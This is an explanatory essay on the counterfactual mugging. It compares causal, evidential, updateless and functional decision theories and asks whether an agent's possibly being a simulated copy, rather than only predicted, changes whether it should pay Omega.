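# Counterfactual mugging: does it matter whether an agent was simulated or only predicted?

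## The counterfactual mugging and the terms needed to discuss it

The counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the field that studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. A very reliable predictor asks an agent for $100 in exchange for nothing. It explains that it tossed a coin before asking, and that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have given the agent $10,000, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay in the present situation. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) presented the problem on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, and asked whether paying could count as winning. One reader pointed to a similar puzzle by Josh von Korff, whose ideas the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described in 2007. The problem is difficult because two arithmetically correct ways of calculating the payoff lead to opposite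 choices.

### The offer and its conditions

Nesov called the predictor Omega. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails, and nothing otherwise. Omega can make this prediction even though it never asks for the money on heads. The agent learns of the arrangement when the coin has already landed tails and Omega is waiting for an answer.

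Several conditions rule out the easy reasons for paying. Omega is honest, so the agent need not suspect a trick. The agent will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn it a reputation or improve its luck in a later round. Paying changes nothing else in the world. The agent also had no warning, which would have let it sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it ever refused Omega, making it cheaper to pay the $100 than to refuse. Nesov also stipulated that the coin lands the same way in practically all branches of reality, because on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it might otherwise land heads in some other branch, where a counterpart of the agent could collect the $10,000.

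An everyday case shows how much these conditions matter. A reader of Nesov's post imagined a lottery with a $10,000 prize and only two $100 tickets left. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another reader thought you owed him the money. But unlike in Omega's case, you have a long friendship with Bob to protect, and his decision to buy the ticket did not depend on a forecast that you would repay him.

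### The value before the toss and after it

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it might face. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define it as a mapping from observations to actions. The two policies to compare in the mugging are paying on tails and refusing on tails. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected payoff, calculated before the coin is tossed.

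| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so anyone who could choose a policy before the toss would choose to pay. Once the coin has landed tails, only the tails column applies, and there paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Between the two calculations, the agent has learned only that the coin landed tails, from a source it trusts completely.

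LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on counterfactual mugging reports general agreement that an agent that can commit in advance to paying should do so. The disagreement is over whether an agent that made no such commitment should pay.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. When Omega asks for $100, paying would cause the agent to lose that money and could not cause Omega to pay out, since Omega pays out only on heads and the coin landed tails. So a CDT agent refuses to pay.

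Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that is the best news about the outcome, given what one knows. One might expect an EDT agent to pay in the counterfactual mugging because of what it does in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it foresees that the agent will take both. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the standard verdicts. The CDT agent takes both boxes, because its choice cannot alter the contents and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. The EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because it expects $1,000,000 given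 that it takes one box and $1,000 given that it takes both.

David Lewis dismissed this evidential reasoning as an "irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, are less sure that he is right. Although it can seem odd to let an act bear on the probability of something it cannot affect, someone working out how well an act would turn out wants to look only at the worlds in which that act occurs. In those worlds, the opaque box is very likely full or very likely empty, depending on the act.

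The EDT agent nevertheless refuses Omega because EDT ranks acts by E(U | act, observations), the expected payoff conditional on the act and on everything the agent has observed. In Newcomb's problem the agent has not looked into the opaque box, so its choice is evidence about what the box contains. In the mugging it has seen the coin land tails. Paying is still strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment, but that prediction affects the payoff only on heads, and the agent now gives heads a probability of zero. So E(U | pay, tails) = −$100 and E(U | refuse, tails) = $0. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the opaque box is made of glass. An EDT agent that can see the million takes both boxes, because it already knows what is inside and its choice gives it no further evidence.

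LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes both EDT and CDT agents as dynamically inconsistent, because if asked early enough they agree to a deal that they later refuse. The EDT agent will commit to paying at any time before it learns how the coin fell, since it treats its own choice as evidence of Omega's prediction. The CDT agent will commit only before Omega gathers its information, say by scanning the agent's brain, because only a commitment made before that point causes a favourable prediction. After the scan it declines to commit, even if the coin has not yet landed. Cooper and colleagues note that timing matters in the same way in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, no CDT agent, however young, will see a reason to commit to taking one box.

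"Ex ante value" can therefore be calculated in more than one way. The $4,950 comes from conditioning on the policy, so Omega's prediction varies with the policy whether or not the policy causes the prediction. Cooper and colleagues define the term this way, and the same definition applies in the cases that follow.

### Updateless choice

An updateless agent pays, because it chooses the policy with the best ex ante value and keeps to it after learning how the coin fell. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), less than five months after Nesov's post according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, and used the mugging as his first example. In his sketch of how to design an artificial agent, the agent considers every place in the world that its decision procedure influences, including Omega's prediction on heads, and picks the output that does best over all of them.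 It still counts the heads branch after learning that the coin landed tails, so it has no reason to change its decision. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a later post on the forum, describes this as two universes of equal weight that both depend on the same decision.

Omega does not have to be infallible for this to work. Dai required only that choosing to pay make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. At these stakes, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough to favour the policy of paying. The expected cost of paying is 0.5 × $100 = $50, and each percentage point added to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth 0.5 × $10,000 × 0.01 = $50.

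Dai later had agents choose whole policies instead of single acts, and an example in LessWrong's entry shows why. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it $10 or $20. The experimenter also works out what the agent would have taken had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that evaluates only its present act may take $10 if it expects that it would have taken $10 in the other case, whereas an agent that chooses one policy for both cases takes $20.

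Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can only help, because an agent that selects a policy can select one that responds to every observation, whereas an agent that always conditions on its observations first cannot imitate every policy. This is right as a claim about ex ante value. But in the world where the coin fell tails, the updateless agent is permanently $100 poorer than the agent that refused. LessWrong's entry on the mugging contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where an agent that takes one box collects the million itself. In the mugging, the entry notes, the benefit goes to another possible self.

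Whether paying is the better policy also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, an equally honest being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying has the higher ex ante value only while p is below about 33%. Another commenter replied that the problem takes Omega's presence as given. That is a fair reading of the problem, but it leaves open which prior an agent should use when it sets its policies for life. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theory about agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls updateless choice elegant but adds that it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation.

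### Which instance am I?

In all of these calculations, the agent knows that it is facing the real Omega after a real toss. If predictors can run copies of the people they predict, the agent may not be justified in believing this. A self-locating belief is a belief about which of several indistinguishable instances one is, such as the real agent or a copy. Philosophers have debated how to form such beliefs mostly through one example, the Sleeping Beauty problem.

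*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives the usual version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the rules but cannot tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

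Thirders answer 1/3. Thirding gives each possible position a credence proportional to the expected number of instances in it. The three positions (Monday after heads, Monday after tails, Tuesday after tails) each have an expected half a waking, so each gets 1/3. Halfers answer 1/2, arguing that Beauty always knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing about the coin. Halfing keeps the prior odds between possible worlds and divides each world's share among the instances in it, so heads keeps 1/2 and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each.

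Cooper and colleagues apply the Sleeping Beauty example to predictors. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem tosses a coin. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, it runs one copy of the agent and fills the box or leaves it empty depending on the copy's choice. One instance of the agent therefore faces the boxes on heads and two do on tails, just as Beauty wakes once on heads and twice on tails. An agent facing the boxes should then have a credence of 1/4 that it is the copy if it is a halfer, and 1/3 if it is a thirder.

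Conitzer thinks the most natural general form of halfing is untenable. In his variant, Beauty wakes on both days whatever happens. Experimenters toss two fair coins and show her the first on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins or the days apart. If she sees heads, her credence that the two coins match should still be 1/2. But a halfer who only eliminates the worlds she can rule out is left with heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads, all equally likely, so her credence is 1/3. She would also reach 1/3 if she saw tails, so she knows on Sunday, when her credence is 1/2, that it will drop to 1/3. Thirding gives 1/2 throughout. Other versions of halfing avoid this problem but give odd results in other cases.

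Beauty's credence determines her choice only in combination with a decision rule. If she is offered the same bet at every waking, with a payoff of h on heads and t on tails, then before the experiment accepting is worth ½h + ½(2t), because on tails she bets twice. A CDT agent considers only the current bet, so with thirding it values accepting at ⅓h + ⅔t, which is proportional to the original sum. An EDT agent takes its acceptance now as evidence that it also accepts at the other waking, so with halfing it gets exactly the original sum. EDT with thirding counts the second waking in both the credence and the payoff, and a bookmaker can exploit that. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that a strategy with the best ex ante value always satisfies both CDT with thirding and EDT with a suitably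 generalised halfing, although inferior strategies can sometimes satisfy them too. The debate over Beauty continues, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer's answer and holds that CDT is the wrong rule for her bets.

LessWrong's entry on updateless choice acknowledges that the CDT and EDT agents described above refuse Omega only if they give no credence to being a copy inside Omega's calculation. An agent that gives that possibility some credence may have a reason to pay even if it isn't updateless. Nesov wrote only that Omega can compute what the agent would have done, which leaves the method open. Omega might use a simulation, which runs the agent's own reasoning, so that the copy faces what looks like the same choice. Or it might use a forecast, which predicts the choice without running that reasoning, perhaps from the agent's past conduct or from a proof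 about its design. The payoffs and the expected gain of $4,950 are the same either way. Would the agent still have that reason to pay if Omega only forecast the choice?

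## A predictor that runs a copy of the agent

Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent. If the coin lands heads, Omega scans the agent, starts the copy, tells the copy that the coin landed tails, and asks it for $100. Omega then gives the real agent $10,000 if the copy agrees to pay and nothing if it refuses. If the coin lands tails, Omega has nothing to predict, so it asks the real agent for the $100.

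An agent that knows how Omega works now has reason to doubt what Omega says about the coin. The copy has the agent's memories, hears the same request and reasons the same way, so an agent facing the request could be either of them. If it is the real agent, the coin landed tails and paying costs $100. If it is the copy, the coin landed heads and paying makes Omega hand over $10,000. The real agent also exists when the coin lands heads, but Omega asks it for nothing then, so an agent facing the request can rule out being in that position.

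A CDT or EDT agent can therefore have a reason to pay without being updateless. The EDT agent refused in the original problem because it gave heads a probability of zero, but if it may be the copy, the coin may have landed heads, so it has to include the $10,000 in its calculation. Neither agent has to think it is probably the copy. If its credence in being the copy is x, paying is worth $10,000x − $100(1 − x), which is positive whenever x is above about 1%.

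The updateless agent makes the same choice for a different reason. It treats the payment on tails and the prediction on heads as two results of one decision. Here, the agent can influence either its physical choice or the prediction, depending on which instance it is, but not both. Cooper and colleagues make this point about the same reasoning in Newcomb's problem.

### Where the idea came from

Philosophers had imagined predictors that use copies long before anyone drew this conclusion. In 1979, David Lewis wrote that a good way to predict his choice in Newcomb's problem would be to put a replica of him in a replica of his predicament and see what it did. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) finds it strange that Lewis and others described such a simulation without noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

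In his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson tried to justify taking one box in Newcomb's problem without believing that a choice can change the past. He argued that a predictor that is never wrong must know practically everything about the chooser. Someone might take one box because they remembered an old quarrel over candy bars at summer camp, counted the letters in a few words connected with it, and got an odd number. A predictor that could foresee this could foresee anything else the person might do, so Aaronson concluded that it must be running a copy of them. Pinching yourself can't show that you aren't the copy, because the copy pinches itself too.

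One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that people can base the choice on any memory or feeling they like. Another reader doubted this, since people have limited computing power and can't draw on everything they have experienced. The dispute matters when a predictor's method is unknown, but in this case Omega runs a copy of the agent by stipulation.

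Neal made a similar suggestion about Newcomb's problem in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), which is mostly about self-locating beliefs, and his 2026 paper works it out in detail. Neal defends CDT, and he thinks you should take both boxes if the predictor merely sorts people into categories and looks up how others in each category chose. But he argues that an accuracy of, say, 99.99% would require simulating the person's thoughts, and that even CDT then recommends taking one box. If your credence that you are the simulation is 1/2, taking one box rather than two is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

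Neal calculates that an EDT agent gains $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, which is almost exactly double the CDT agent's gain when the accuracy is close to 1. The CDT agent counts only the effect of its own choice, while the EDT agent also takes its choice as evidence about the other instance. In Newcomb's problem, the real participant and the simulation exist in the same world and affect the same payout. The difference between the agents' calculations disappears in the mugging if Omega runs a copy only on heads, because only one instance then faces the request in each world.

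Neal's argument assumes functionalism, the view that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a conscious person is itself conscious. Someone who rejects functionalism can reply that they are conscious, so they can't be the simulation. Neal accepts that his argument would then fail. He also doubts that anyone could copy a human being perfectly. Quantum mechanics rules out duplicating an unknown state exactly, and a person's choice might depend on something as small as whether their pencil breaks while they work out the odds.

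A program running on an ordinary digital computer would be much easier to copy, together with its whole environment. But Neal declines to say that such a program should choose as a human should, because he is unsure whether running the same program on two computers produces two conscious beings or one, and the credences depend on the number.

### How confident should the agent be that it is the copy?

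If Omega runs a copy only on heads, the real agent faces the request on tails and the copy faces it on heads. Each world contains exactly one instance that faces the request. Thirding and halfing therefore agree on a credence of 1/2 for each position. Paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as the policy of paying has before the coin flip.

Omega might instead run a copy whichever way the coin falls, perhaps because it likes to have its prediction ready before the toss. On tails it ignores what the copy answered. An agent facing the request could now be the copy on heads, the real agent on tails, or the copy on tails. Each position contains half an instance on average, so thirding gives each a credence of 1/3. The copy on tails affects nobody's money, and paying is worth

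(1/3 × $10,000) − (1/3 × $100) + (1/3 × $0) = $3,300.

The agent is no worse off, because the policy of paying still has an ex ante value of $4,950. The CDT agent gets $3,300 because it calculates the effect of only one instance's choice, and an average of 1.5 instances now face the request each time Omega plays (1.5 × $3,300 = $4,950). Under thirding, extra copies whose answers Omega ignores reduce the expected gain and the expected cost in the same proportion, so they never change whether paying is worthwhile.

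Under halfing, a CDT agent's choice can differ from the best ex ante policy. The agent assigns credence 1/2 to being the copy on heads. On tails there are two instances, so it assigns only 1/4 to being the real agent, the only instance that loses money by paying. It therefore gives that loss too little weight. At a reward of $10,000 this doesn't affect the choice. But if the reward is only $60 and Omega still asks for $100, the policy of paying loses $20 ex ante, since 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $100 = −$20. A CDT agent that uses halfing pays anyway, because it calculates 0.5 × $60 − 0.25 × $100 = +$5.

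The table gives the value of paying rather than refusing, for each combination of decision rule and credence, when Omega always runs a copy.

| Method | Reward of $10,000 | Reward of $150 | Reward of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value of the policy | +$4,950 | +$25 | −$20 |
| CDT with thirding | +$3,300 | +$16.67 | −$13.33 |
| CDT with halfing | +$4,975 | +$50 | +$5 |
| EDT with halfing | +$4,950 | +$25 | −$20 |
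| EDT with thirding | +$3,266.67 | −$16.67 | −$46.67 |

As with Beauty's bets, EDT matches the ex ante value exactly when the agent uses halfing, but gives tails too much weight when the agent uses thirding. An EDT agent that uses thirding therefore turns down a $150 reward that would be worth having.

These results favour thirding for a CDT agent, but they don't show that thirding is the right way to form beliefs. Neal's 2006 paper gives a reason that doesn't depend on bets. He thinks you should condition on the fact that someone has exactly your memories and perceptions, but not on the further fact that this person is you. Each additional instance is another chance for someone to have those experiences, so a world with two instances gets about twice the weight of a world with one. This works only if the instances differ slightly, because a second instance with precisely the same experiences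 doesn't make it any likelier that someone has them. Neal's reason is therefore good when the copy is a slightly imperfect copy of a human being, but doubtful when it is an exact copy of a program.

### Good policies and bad ones that a CDT agent may keep

Thirding agrees with the ex ante calculation well beyond these examples. A policy is ratifiable if a CDT agent that expects to follow it sees no gain in deviating. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved that every policy with the best ex ante value is ratifiable for a CDT agent that uses thirding, which is the general result behind Beauty's bets. Cooper and colleagues restate the result and note that it covers cases in which the world depends on the agent's policy only through exact copies. Jessica Taylor later proved much the same result for agents that face a series of situations without remembering the earlier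 ones. She named the counterfactual mugging, with an Omega that simulates the agent, as a problem of this kind.

To prove this, suppose a policy sometimes leads the agent to choose an act that is worse, by the agent's own calculation, than another available act. Shifting a little probability from the worse act to the better one changes the ex ante value by the gain at each position multiplied by the expected number of instances there. Thirding uses those same expected numbers as its weights, so the shift raises the ex ante value, and the original policy can't have been the best.

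The reverse is false, because a policy that no small change can improve may still be much worse than a very different one. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails. On heads, it runs two copies and gives the real agent $100 only if both pay. Thirding gives a credence of 1/3 to being the real agent and 2/3 to being one of the copies. An agent that expects every instance to pay reasons that if it is a copy, the other copy will pay, so the reward depends entirely on its own answer. It values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = +$33. Paying is therefore ratifiable, but the policy loses 50 cents ex ante, since 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50. The two values differ because each copy credits itself with the whole reward, so the first calculation counts the $100 twice.

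Refusing is also ratifiable, and here it is the better policy. If the other copy will refuse, paying achieves nothing on heads and still costs $101 on tails. A third ratifiable policy is to pay with a probability of 50.5%. At that probability the agent is indifferent between paying and refusing, so it has no reason to change. But this policy loses about $12.75 ex ante, more than any other policy.

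Using two copies can also cause a problem at the original stakes. Suppose Omega asks for $100 and offers $10,000, again only if both copies pay. The policy of paying is worth $4,950, but an agent that is certain the other copy will refuse should refuse too. To justify paying, the agent needs only to think there is more than a 0.5% chance that the other copy will pay. But a CDT agent that is sure of its own refusal has no reason to think so, even if it knows that it might be a copy.

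Wei Dai, who proposed updateless choice, considers this a serious defect in CDT with thirding and illustrates it with a simpler example. A driver comes to two exits that look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so he should obviously keep driving. But if he expects always to take the exit, he must be at the first one, since he would never have reached the second. If he drove on just this once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0 instead of 1, so he takes the first exit. CDT with thirding allows this, which Dai thinks is plainly crazy.

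Dai's objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it limits what one can conclude from it. The theorem guarantees that the best policy is among those a CDT agent could settle on. To be sure of settling on that one, the agent needs a further rule for choosing between ratifiable policies. If the rule is to pick the policy with the highest ex ante value, the agent is using the updateless agent's method.

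EDT with halfing does better in these examples, because the agent expects the other instances to do whatever it does. The driver keeps driving, and the agent refuses to pay $101. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, says that EDT with halfing generally leads to the same decisions as CDT with thirding, though their decisions can differ in the driver's case. However, EDT coordinates instances that observe the same thing, but not necessarily instances that observe different things, as in the earlier example of the experimenter who offers $10 or $20.

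Sometimes the best policy is to leave the choice partly to chance. Neal imagines a predictor in Newcomb's problem that runs three imperfect simulations and goes with the majority. If all three were certain to take one box, no single simulation could change the prediction, and the real participant could safely take the extra $1,000. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. In the mugging, if the predictor runs three copies on heads, the best policy is to pay about 99.83% of the time, which earns about four cents more on average than always paying. Neal concludes that randomising in this way could not help if the real participant and the simulations were literally one person who had to make one choice.

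### What if the copy cares only about itself?

The argument so far assumes that the copy wants the real agent to have the $10,000. But the copy will never spend the money, and Omega will presumably switch it off once it has answered. If the copy cares only about what happens to itself, it has no reason to pay. An equally selfish agent that doesn't know whether it is the copy has no reason to pay either, because paying would gain it nothing if it is the copy and cost it $100 if it is the real agent.

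Neal considers the same possibility in Newcomb's problem. A participant who, if simulated, wouldn't care about the real person should choose as though they were real. CDT then recommends both boxes again, while EDT still recommends one. The consequence is worse in the mugging, where even EDT stops recommending payment. An agent that chooses as though it were real again treats the coin as having landed tails, so it leaves the $10,000 out of its calculation.

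Aaronson answered in the comments on his post that your goal is, by assumption, to maximise the earnings of the real you, whether you are the real one or the simulation. That makes the problem well defined, but it won't persuade anyone who has a different goal. Neal tries to show that the different goal is unreasonable. The simulation thinks almost exactly as the real participant does and never knows that it isn't the real participant, so he would find it bizarre if the simulation felt no sympathy for that person. He also doubts that such indifference is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and someone who didn't care about others merely because they weren't "me" would have no reason to care about their own future self.

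This last step needs more support. You might care about your future self because it will develop out of your present body and mind, however much it changes along the way. The real agent who spends the $10,000 does not develop out of the copy. An agent could coherently value this continuity and refuse to make sacrifices for someone who merely resembles it.

Armstrong takes agents' selfishness as given and shows how much it affects their decisions. Two nationalists may both believe in "my country right or wrong" and still want opposite things, because "my" refers to different countries. Likewise, two identical copies that both want money for "me" have different preferences. He illustrates this with Sleeping Beauty, who at each waking can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she devotes all her winnings to a single cause, both of her purchases on tails count, and she should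 pay up to 67 pence for each coupon. If she cares about the average winnings of her wakings, the two purchases count as one, and she should pay no more than 50 pence. She can work out either price before the experiment from the coin's probability of 1/2 for each side, without deciding how confident she should be in tails when she wakes.

Armstrong develops anthropic decision theory from such cases. In this theory, agents link their decisions with those of any others willing to do the same, then maximise expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the different worlds. He also assumes that an agent can commit itself in advance to a later decision, unless the later instance has different preferences. The selfish copy falls under this exception because it cares only about itself, while the agent may have wanted all its copies to pay.

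How serious this objection is depends on the agent. Some agents want something other than their own welfare, such as more paperclips or higher shareholder value, to use Armstrong's examples. The objection doesn't apply to them, because they don't care which instance has the money. A copy doesn't have to be completely unselfish, either. Since $10,000 is a hundred times $100, it is enough for the agent, if it is the copy, to value a dollar for its original at slightly more than one cent of its own money. The objection therefore excuses refusal only by an agent that is almost entirely indifferent to its original.

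Armstrong also suspects that this kind of selfishness wouldn't last in agents that could redefine it. In the mugging, for example, a selfish agent that expects Omega to copy it would want, before the toss, the copy to care about the original, because otherwise the agent has no chance of getting the $10,000.

### Is Omega still honest?

Nesov stipulated that Omega is trustworthy, and the agent believes the coin landed tails only because Omega told it so. But if Omega runs a copy of the agent when the coin lands heads, it falsely tells that copy that the coin landed tails. The same happens in Newcomb's problem, where a simulated participant is told that the predictor has already decided, although the predictor is still waiting to see what the simulation does.

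If Omega never says anything false to anyone, copies included, then an agent told that the coin landed tails can be sure that it did, and so can be sure that it is not a copy being run on heads. It then loses the reason to pay that came from the chance of being a copy. The argument therefore works only if Omega is honest with real people but willing to mislead the copies it makes of them. Neal acknowledges a related difficulty with Newcomb's problem. He requires that participants have no real doubts about the set-up, but someone who might be a simulation can't be sure that the boxes are already full or empty. He says that if this disqualifies such cases, then Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

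Omega can avoid the lie by saying, "Either the coin landed tails, or you are a copy I am running to find out what you would do on tails." This is true whichever instance hears it, and the payoffs are the same as before. An agent that cares only about real money should give the same answer it would have given to the lie. An agent that also cares about its own survival might prefer to delay its answer, because it now knows there is a good chance that Omega will switch it off as soon as it replies.

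Someone who suspects that they are a simulation might also wonder whether there is a real agent or any money at all. Neal sets this worry aside, although he admits that it would matter a great deal in practice. If the whole mugging is imaginary, paying costs nothing, so that possibility gives no reason to refuse. The danger is that the request for $100 is real and the offer of $10,000 is not, and the more credence the agent gives this, the weaker the case for paying. An Omega that made its prediction without running a copy could honestly say that the coin landed tails, but the agent would then need another reason to think that it might not be the real one.

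## A predictor that forecasts the choice without running a copy

In this version, Omega never runs a copy of the agent. It predicts whether the agent would pay by reading the agent's design or studying a record of the agent's past behavior. The coin, the $100 and the $10,000 stay the same.

The policy of paying still has an ex ante value of $4,950, because that figure depends on how well Omega's prediction matches the policy, not on how Omega made the prediction. But the agent can no longer justify paying on the grounds that it might be a copy, because only the real agent ever faces the request, and only on tails. When Omega says the coin landed tails, the agent can believe it and give heads a probability of zero. Under both CDT and EDT, paying then has a value of −$100, as in the original problem.

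This assumes that the agent knows how Omega works. If the agent has a credence of more than 1% that Omega runs a copy on heads, the earlier reason to pay applies again. In what follows, the agent is sure that Omega doesn't run a copy.

### Bill's idle simulation

A LessWrong reader invented an example to test whether the chance of being a copy can be the reason to pay. In the example, Omega only forecasts your choice. But your friend Bill has decided that if you ever play this game and the coin lands heads, he will simulate you as you were just beforehand and have the simulation hear Omega ask for $100. Nothing Bill does affects Omega or your payoff.

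When you hear the request, you could be the real agent on tails or Bill's simulation on heads, with a probability of 1/2 each. If the chance of being a copy were alone a reason to pay, Bill would have given you a reason to pay by running a program whose output nobody uses, which is hard to believe.

Another reader, who had defended the argument that you might be a copy, replied that you should count only what each instance's choice causes. If you are real, paying costs you $100. If you are Bill's simulation, paying achieves nothing, because Omega made its forecast without consulting Bill. Paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50, so you should refuse. If Omega runs the copy itself and acts on the answer, the copy's choice causes the $10,000 payment, so by the same rule you should pay.

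This reply protects a CDT agent from Bill, but an EDT agent can't use it. The example's inventor pointed out that if the coin landed heads and Omega is never wrong, paying is conclusive evidence that you will get the prize, even if it doesn't cause the prize. An EDT agent accepts that reasoning, so when Bill is involved it values paying at $4,950 and pays.

Bill has changed only what the agent knows about the coin, which a blindfold could also do. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the million was there. By the same logic, an EDT agent that expects to meet Omega should be willing to pay Bill almost $4,950 for his useless simulation.

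The inventor also offered a version without a simulation. If the coin lands heads, Bill collects your winnings, then impersonates Omega perfectly and asks you for money. If you pay him, he returns your $100 along with the $10,000. If you refuse, he has nothing to pass on, because Omega foresaw your refusal. You are real whichever way the coin landed, and an EDT agent still pays because it doesn't know which way that was. The EDT agent's reason for paying therefore doesn't depend on being a copy. For the CDT agent, a copy matters only if its answer affects the money. When Omega only makes a forecast and Bill isn't involved, neither agent has a reason to pay.

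### Functional decision theory

An updateless agent still pays, because the forecast depends on the agent's policy just as a copy's answer would. This requires the agent to imagine how the world would be if it had observed something else, which *Embedded Agency* calls an "observation counterfactual". Someone who has already seen tails may ask why they should think that way, and functional decision theory (FDT) offers an answer.

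FDT tells an agent to treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and to choose the output that leads to the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. The calculators may have different designs and neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and think it connects a choice to any competent prediction of it, whether the predictor uses a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, doesn't count, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

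The difference from CDT is easiest to see in the quantities that the two theories maximise:

- CDT: E(U | do(act = a), observations)
- FDT: E(U | do(output of the decision function for these observations = a))

Here U is the payoff, and "do" means setting something to a chosen value and recalculating only what depends on it. In FDT, the agent sets the output of its decision function, so any forecast of that output changes too. The agent uses its observations only to identify which output it is now choosing, and doesn't rule out worlds that conflict with them.

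Yudkowsky and Soares don't work through the counterfactual mugging, but their formula gives a value for paying. The agent chooses its output for the case where the coin landed tails and Omega asks for $100. If that output is "pay", the agent loses $100 on tails and receives $10,000 on heads. The coin doesn't depend on the output, so heads and tails each keep a probability of 1/2, and paying has an expected value of $4,950.

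The agent pays mainly because of its unusual treatment of observations. If it ruled out heads before considering its output, it would refuse for the same reason as an EDT agent. Yudkowsky's earlier theory, timeless decision theory, had trouble at this point. An older LessWrong entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes that theory's answer to the mugging as undefined. It adds that Yudkowsky favoured paying if the problem kept recurring, because that would improve the agent's chances in the next round.

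In the examples that Yudkowsky and Soares use to defend this treatment of observations, the agent's choice affects what it is likely to see. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for instance, an FDT agent that sees the million still leaves the extra $1,000, because an agent that took both boxes would probably have seen an empty box. The mugging is different because agents that refuse see tails exactly as often as agents that pay, and refusing is consistent with everything the agent has observed. The FDT agent must therefore give weight to a world that it knows isn't the actual one, and it can't say that refusing would have kept it out of its present situation.

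FDT also needs a way to tell which forecasts depend on the agent's decision. *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, another LessWrong post, proposes looking for correlations that survive when someone changes the agent's source code. An Omega that reads the code passes this test, because new code would lead to a new forecast. An Omega that bases its forecast on where the agent was manufactured fails it. A record of past conduct is useful if the same code produced that conduct. The version of FDT that Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, also relies on subjunctive dependence. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, perhaps the largest open problem for the theory is how an agent could discover these dependencies from experience.

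### What the agent would have committed to

Abram Demski's argument for paying doesn't depend on copies or a theory of subjunctive dependence. When Chris Leong asked on LessWrong why anyone should pay, Demski replied that people think about how to make decisions before they face most of them. If you think about the mugging now, you will want your future self to pay Omega, because paying has the higher expected value. Demski concluded that you should be suspicious of any way of deciding that makes you want to commit to an act and then do something else when the time comes.

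He illustrated this with a trip to the grocery store. It makes sense to set out for the store and go home when you learn that it is closed. But if you had decided to go even if it was closed, and then turned back because it was, you would have abandoned your plan over something the plan had already taken into account. An agent that wants to pay if the coin lands tails, and then refuses because it did, makes the same mistake.

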